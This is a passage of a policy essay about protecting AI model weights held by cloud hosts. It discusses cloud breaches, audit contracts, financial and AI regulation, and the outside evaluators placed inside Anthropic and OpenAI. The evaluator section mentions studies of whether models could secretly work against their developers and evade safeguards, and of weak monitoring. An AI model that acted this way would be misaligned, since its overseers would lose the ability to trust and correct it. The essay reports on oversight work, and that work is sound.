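The bank had to form a compliance committee and report to the OCC every quarter until the regulator ended the order, according to American Banker's *Capital One released from consent order related to 2019 data breach*. In November 2019, AWS also released a safer version of the service that gives rented machines information about themselves, including temporary login credentials, according to BTW Media's *Capital One's metadata breach*. Customers could require their machines to use the new version, which helped but gave each customer one more setting to get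 right.

### Software that customers didn't know they had

In 2021 Wiz found a management program, OMI, that didn't fit the usual division of patching between provider and customer. Azure installed it on customers' Linux machines when they turned on certain features, such as log collection. It ran with the highest privileges, and most customers had never heard of it.

Wiz's *"Secret" Agent Exposes Azure Customers To Unauthorized Code Execution* (2021) describes four flaws in OMI. The worst let an outsider take over a machine if its management port was open to the internet. Most of the affected Azure features kept that port closed, so in those cases only someone who already had some access to the machine could exploit the flaws. In a small sample of Azure customers, more than 65% were at risk without knowing it.

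Microsoft released a fix on September 14, but its first instructions didn't work because Azure machines weren't set up to download from where Microsoft had put the new version. Microsoft corrected the instructions within hours, but the next day Azure was still installing the vulnerable version on new machines. By September 17, criminals were trying to exploit the flaw on a large scale, and Microsoft had begun to update some of the affected services itself.

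Microsoft eventually published a list of who had to patch what and revised it repeatedly until October 5. This table condenses the final version, from Microsoft's *Additional Guidance Regarding OMI Vulnerabilities within Azure VM Management Extensions* (2021).

| Where OMI was running | Who had to update it |
|---|---|
| Managed platforms that included it by default | Microsoft |
| Azure machines on which an Azure feature had installed it | Microsoft, with customers updating any machine that still showed as vulnerable |
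| Azure's data-processing clusters | Microsoft, or the customer if its settings blocked automatic updates |
| Copies that customers had installed separately | Customer |
| Machines in the customer's own data center | Customer |

This division is reasonable, but Microsoft settled it only after attacks had started. According to Wiz's *The cloud gray zone*, Microsoft at first expected customers to update a program they didn't know they had. An auditor could easily have missed the program too. The customer's auditor would check whether the customer had patched the software in its inventory, which probably didn't include OMI. The provider's auditor might regard a program on a customer's machine as the customer's responsibility.

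Microsoft later added an option that updates several of these programs automatically, and Wiz's *Securing Azure middleware agents with new auto-patching capabilities* urges customers to turn it on. Wiz had found similar programs at other major providers, so it also started a public list of software that cloud companies install on customers' machines. A lab could compare that list with what is running on the machines that handle its weights.

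### Drones over the data center

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Another landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it, according to the AWS statement in Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* cites the Uptime Institute, a data center research group, as calling the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider.

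AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centers placed far enough apart that one fire or power failure shouldn't stop more than one group. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE region. Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that the usual backup arrangements failed because several sites were damaged at once. Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the outages reached banks and payment services. AWS warned customers that recovery would take a long time.

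It's hard to say that anyone's control failed. On March 1, AWS could have had all the building safeguards that customers such as Iterative assume it has, in good working order. Customers decide whether to pay more to keep a second copy of their systems in another region. A company in the UAE could have passed the same check of its outage settings that Iterative passed and still gone offline.

*Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE, threatened data centers* reports that the US military used AWS to run an unclassified version of Claude, but the military didn't disclose whether the strikes had affected it.

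The obvious precaution for a lab is to run its models in more than one region, but each region needs its own copy of the weights, in buildings with their own technicians, which adds to the exposure that worried Habryka. SOC 2 treats availability and confidentiality as separate categories, so an auditor could approve the lab's backups without considering that they had made theft easier. One compromise would be to copy only the models that customers use and keep unreleased ones at fewer sites.

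A strike could also weaken protection against theft at the damaged building, because doors, cameras and alarms may stop working while disks survive. Encryption would then matter more than usual, provided the keys were stored elsewhere.

### The failures that nobody found

These six cases can't show how often cloud controls fail or which provider is safest. Four involve Microsoft, partly because governments use its products widely and reporters and investigators have examined it closely. The Cyber Safety Review Board did find that other providers managed their keys better than Microsoft. But when ProPublica asked whether other providers used digital escorts, AWS and Google declined to comment on the record and Oracle didn't reply.

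A list of known failures also leaves out the failures that audits prevented. If an auditor finds an old signing key and the provider replaces it before anyone steals it, there is no breach to report. Audits may therefore prevent many more failures than these cases suggest.

The larger problem is that theft can go undetected. The State Department caught Storm-0558 because it had paid for extra logs, and agencies without them couldn't have run the same check. Microsoft kept the relevant logs for only 30 days, so the intrusion may have started earlier than Microsoft reported. In the Entra case, Microsoft's finding that nobody had abused the flaw depends on internal records that customers can't inspect. Theft of model weights is even harder to detect, because the thief copies them and the original keeps working. If a lab has never detected a theft at its host, the reason might be that security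 is good or that the logs are poor.

The board recommended that providers log all access to their most important keys, and keep those logs for as long as a key is in use and at least two years afterward. A lab could ask its host to do the same for the keys that protect its weights. If a copy of its model turned up elsewhere, the lab could then search the logs for signs of the theft, though they wouldn't help if the thief had used a route that the host didn't log.

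## Who can inspect both sides of the boundary?

No outside party seems to have full access to both the lab's and the host's controls over model weights. The lab can examine its own systems but mostly has to read about the host's. European financial supervisors can enter a hyperscaler's data centers, but they do so to protect banks. AI laws make the lab responsible for protecting its weights. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI mainly study how models behave.

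### What a cloud contract lets a customer see

In a standard cloud contract, the right to audit is mostly a right to read the provider's own audit reports. Under AWS's data processing addendum, a customer audits AWS by instructing it to carry out the audits it already commissions. If the customer asks for something different and AWS refuses, the customer may end the contract. Microsoft also offers its existing reports first. If those can't satisfy the customer's legal duties, the two companies agree on the scope, timing and fees of a further audit. Google lets a customer or its chosen auditor inspect when data protection law requires it, but Google can charge for the inspection and object to an auditor that competes with it.

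These terms wouldn't help a lab much. They exist to satisfy privacy law, so they cover personal data, and a file of model weights usually isn't personal data. Google's clause about competitors would probably force Anthropic to send an outside firm instead of its own security engineers. Ending the contract is also a poor remedy for a lab that can't easily switch cloud providers.

A lab that size presumably negotiates its own terms, but they are secret. US securities rules let a company redact parts of a filed contract that aren't material and that it treats as confidential, so even a public filing may not show what a tenant can inspect. Anthropic says on its Transparency Hub that its contracts require vendors hosting its data or infrastructure to keep a documented security program, undergo independent security audits and hold recognized certifications. Anthropic doesn't mention a right to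 choose the auditor or send its own.

A lab has a better case for inspection when it is the only tenant, because in a shared building the cloud company can reasonably object that one customer's inspectors might see another customer's equipment. A sole tenant could ask for badge records, a say in who guards the site and permission to visit unannounced. In a shared building, the lab may have to settle for records of what the host's staff did. For example, Google sells Access Transparency, which logs many of its employees' actions on a customer's content. But the host produces these logs, so they are weaker evidence against its own management.

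### Supervisors who can enter a data center

Banks had this problem before AI labs did. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, deals with it through contracts and through direct oversight of the largest suppliers.

When a bank depends on a technology supplier for a critical or important function, DORA requires the contract to give the bank, its chosen auditor and its regulator rights of access, inspection and audit. The bank and the supplier can agree on another form of assurance if an inspection would affect other customers. Banks can also pool their audits so that one team inspects for several of them.

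Supplementary rules from 2025 extend these rights to subcontractors that support such a function. Suppose a French bank uses OpenAI's models to decide which payments to block, and OpenAI runs the service on Azure. The bank should then have a right to inspect both OpenAI and Microsoft. This is probably the closest any outsider comes to a legal right to inspect both sides. But the right covers only the service the bank uses, so it wouldn't extend to a training cluster in Texas. A bank also has little reason to spend money checking whether someone could copy OpenAI's weights, since a theft wouldn't stop its payments.

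The EU's three financial supervisory authorities choose which technology companies to oversee directly, based on how much damage each company's failure would do to the financial system. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, and the data center landlords Equinix and Digital Realty. It did not include OpenAI or Anthropic. The UK has a similar regime for what it calls critical third parties.

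| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the companies | The three supervisory authorities | The Treasury |
| Who oversees them | One of the three, as lead overseer | The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority |
| Companies chosen | 19 in November 2025 | None by January 2026, a year after the rules took effect |
| Ways to investigate | Demand documents, interview staff, inspect sites | Demand information, order a report from an outside expert, appoint investigators |
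| Ways to force a change | Recommendations to the company; as a last resort, national regulators can make banks stop using it | Orders to the company, public censure, limits or a ban on serving financial firms |

The lead overseer's review expressly includes the physical security of data centers. If a company obstructs the review, the overseer can impose daily penalties of up to 1% of the company's average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. These penalties don't apply to a company that cooperates with the review but ignores the overseer's advice.

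Geography is a bigger obstacle for AI labs. The overseer can inspect a site outside the EU only if the site serves EU financial firms, the company consents and the local authorities don't object. Labs do much of their training in the United States, where the overseer could not inspect a site that serves no EU financial firms.

US bank regulators can also examine companies that perform services for banks, under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Federal Reserve examiners had visited an AWS facility in Virginia. An Amazon employee accompanied them, and they read documents on Amazon's laptops but couldn't take anything away.

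A financial supervisor could eventually oversee a lab directly. The EU and UK regimes both apply to technology suppliers in general, so either could cover OpenAI or Anthropic if enough banks came to depend on their models. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the government to designate major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. But the supervisor would still focus on keeping financial services running, much as FedRAMP focuses on federal data, so a lab could satisfy the supervisor while protecting its unreleased models badly.

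### Legal duties to protect weights

The EU's AI Act deals with weights more directly. It requires the maker of a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk, a category that covers the most capable models, to adequately protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. The maker has this duty even when another company owns the building.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. The lab first defines a security goal, which names the attackers it intends to stop and has to include insiders. It then protects any weights it hasn't made public, with measures such as these:

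- a register of every device and location where it stores the weights;
- encryption of the weights in storage and in transit;
- confidential computing, where feasible, while the weights are in use;
- limits on who can enter the data center, and regular inspections for unauthorized people or devices;
- background checks on employees and contractors who could get access to the weights.

A lab that rents its machines can keep the register and encrypt the files, but it has to put the remaining duties in its contract with the host. The last item also raises again the disagreement between Habryka and Karnofsky about insiders. An Amazon technician could broadly count as an Anthropic contractor, but Anthropic could reasonably read "contractor" more narrowly. Few hosts would want a customer to vet their staff.

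The European Commission's AI Office checks compliance and has had enforcement powers since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model through an API or its source code, and seek fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply to the model's maker, and the Act doesn't expressly let the AI Office inspect a host's data center. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also signed the Code, but as makers of their own models, so their signatures don't commit them to protecting Claude.

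California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less. A large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". This wording covers a cloud provider's staff whether or not they count as insiders. But the developer chooses its own safeguards, and the law doesn't set a minimum standard for them or require an independent audit. An earlier draft would have required yearly audits from 2030.

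Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, to comply with SB 53, and the framework covers how the company protects model weights. If Anthropic misrepresented its compliance with the framework, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But someone would first have to discover the misrepresentation, and the law doesn't provide for inspections. Even a known theft of model weights may not be a reportable critical safety incident, because the definition covers theft only if it results in death or injury.

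### The evaluators inside the labs

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began arranging for outside evaluators to work in their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it shows the evidence to a third party that publishes conclusions.

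Anthropic has given METR's six-person team company hardware, desks and roughly the same tools as its own risk assessment staff, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report. Anthropic withholds a few categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. It encourages employees to share the rest with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

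OpenAI signed up four organizations for narrower projects. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the scope of each project.

| Assessor at OpenAI | Subject | Staff and time, where known |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
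| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the systems that monitor models | |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December |

None of these projects is about who can enter a data center or copy a file of weights, and neither company's announcement mentions access to a host's buildings, staff or records. Depending on the project, OpenAI's assessors can get access to model checkpoints (saved copies of a model), source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to staff. Accenture, which also evaluates models for Anthropic, has a similar focus on models, alignment and safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

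The access therefore seems to stop at the lab, and the lab couldn't easily extend it, because Anthropic can give METR only the access it has itself. If its contract with AWS doesn't let Anthropic's engineers inspect the servers, Anthropic can't let METR inspect them either. Even sharing AWS's SOC 2 report could be a problem, because AWS provides it under a confidentiality agreement. METR runs its own platform on AWS and already reads that report each year, so it may know more about AWS's controls as a customer than as Anthropic's evaluator.

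METR could still check how Anthropic oversees the partners that host its weights without leaving Anthropic's office. Anthropic has written that these partners must have controls equivalent to its own, and it lists checking safety commitments among the things embedded evaluators can do. An evaluator could ask for the contract clause behind that requirement, the latest evidence from each host and the name of the person who reviewed it. This would catch a neglected review like those of the five military officials, but it wouldn't show whether the host's evidence was true.

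The evaluators might also be unable to publish what they found. METR doesn't need Anthropic's approval to publish its analysis, but Anthropic can remove information in agreed categories and makes the final decision on what belongs in them, as 春夏冬 reports. In November, METR freely published the main conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Details of a host's security would be at least as sensitive, and they would also be another company's secrets.

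OpenAI's terms are tighter. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasizes Apollo's right to explain publicly the limits on its work. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Mowshowitz. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the nonprofit can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full findings. These unreleased models are the ones whose theft would matter most. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised access comparable to an employee's, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), but Transluce writes that it doesn't have this.

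Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also doubts METR's independence because it shares a research center with some AI lab staff and its own staff have social ties to the labs. The objection about authority is right, and it matters even more for the host, AWS. A bank examiner can rely on the law when the bank or its supplier refuses to answer, but METR can only publish that Anthropic refused. METR also has no agreement with AWS about Anthropic's weights.

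### Should a regulator inspect the hosts?

The case for direct supervision rests on failures that customers can't see, such as Microsoft's old signing key and its flawed login service. A regulator with a legal right to enter could ask for the list of active keys, question the technicians and compare their answers with what the host tells its customers. It could also do this once for all the labs that use the host.

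Some evidence suggests that this kind of access changes an inspector's mind. In October, METR published a review of Anthropic's August risk report after reading a confidential version. According to 春夏冬, the unpublished examples persuaded METR that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public version suggested. A host's confidential records could change an inspector's view just as much, for better or worse.

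The EU already has a legal basis for part of this. Under its NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, national authorities can inspect large cloud and data center companies on site, whether or not they serve banks. During an inspection, an authority could also ask about the protection of model weights, including which employees could read a customer's data in memory and who reviews the logs. But the authority's duty is to keep essential services secure in general, and it may not have anyone who knows how a lab stores a model.

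The most obvious drawback is duplicated work. Hyperscalers face SOC 2, ISO and FedRAMP assessors as well as financial supervisors, and many of them check the same physical controls. Reviews that go deeper than a certificate also take a lot of time. For a trial review of one part of Anthropic's February risk report, the biosecurity group SecureBio received 110 pages of extra material and sent more than 70 follow-up questions over two months, according to 春夏冬. A regulator could limit the burden by accepting existing tests of guards and cameras and focusing on operator access, which those tests cover poorly.

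A more serious drawback is that an inspector who knew which buildings held each lab's weights, and how the host protected them, would be an obvious target for a foreign intelligence agency. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. Attackers stole a key for using public models in March 2026, and in May they probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses. Inspectors could reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive records at the host's site and leaving them there, as the Federal Reserve's examiners did at AWS. However, they would then have less evidence to support a finding that the host disputed.

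Supervision could also deepen the labs' dependence on a few providers. A hyperscaler can afford a permanent team to deal with inspectors, while a smaller host might struggle with the cost and lose its AI customers.

Under DORA, a regulator's last resort is to make banks leave the provider, which is already drastic for a bank. A frontier lab might have nowhere to move a training run, so its host would have little reason to take that threat seriously. The UK model suits labs better in this respect because regulators can order a designated company to fix the problem while its customers stay where they are.
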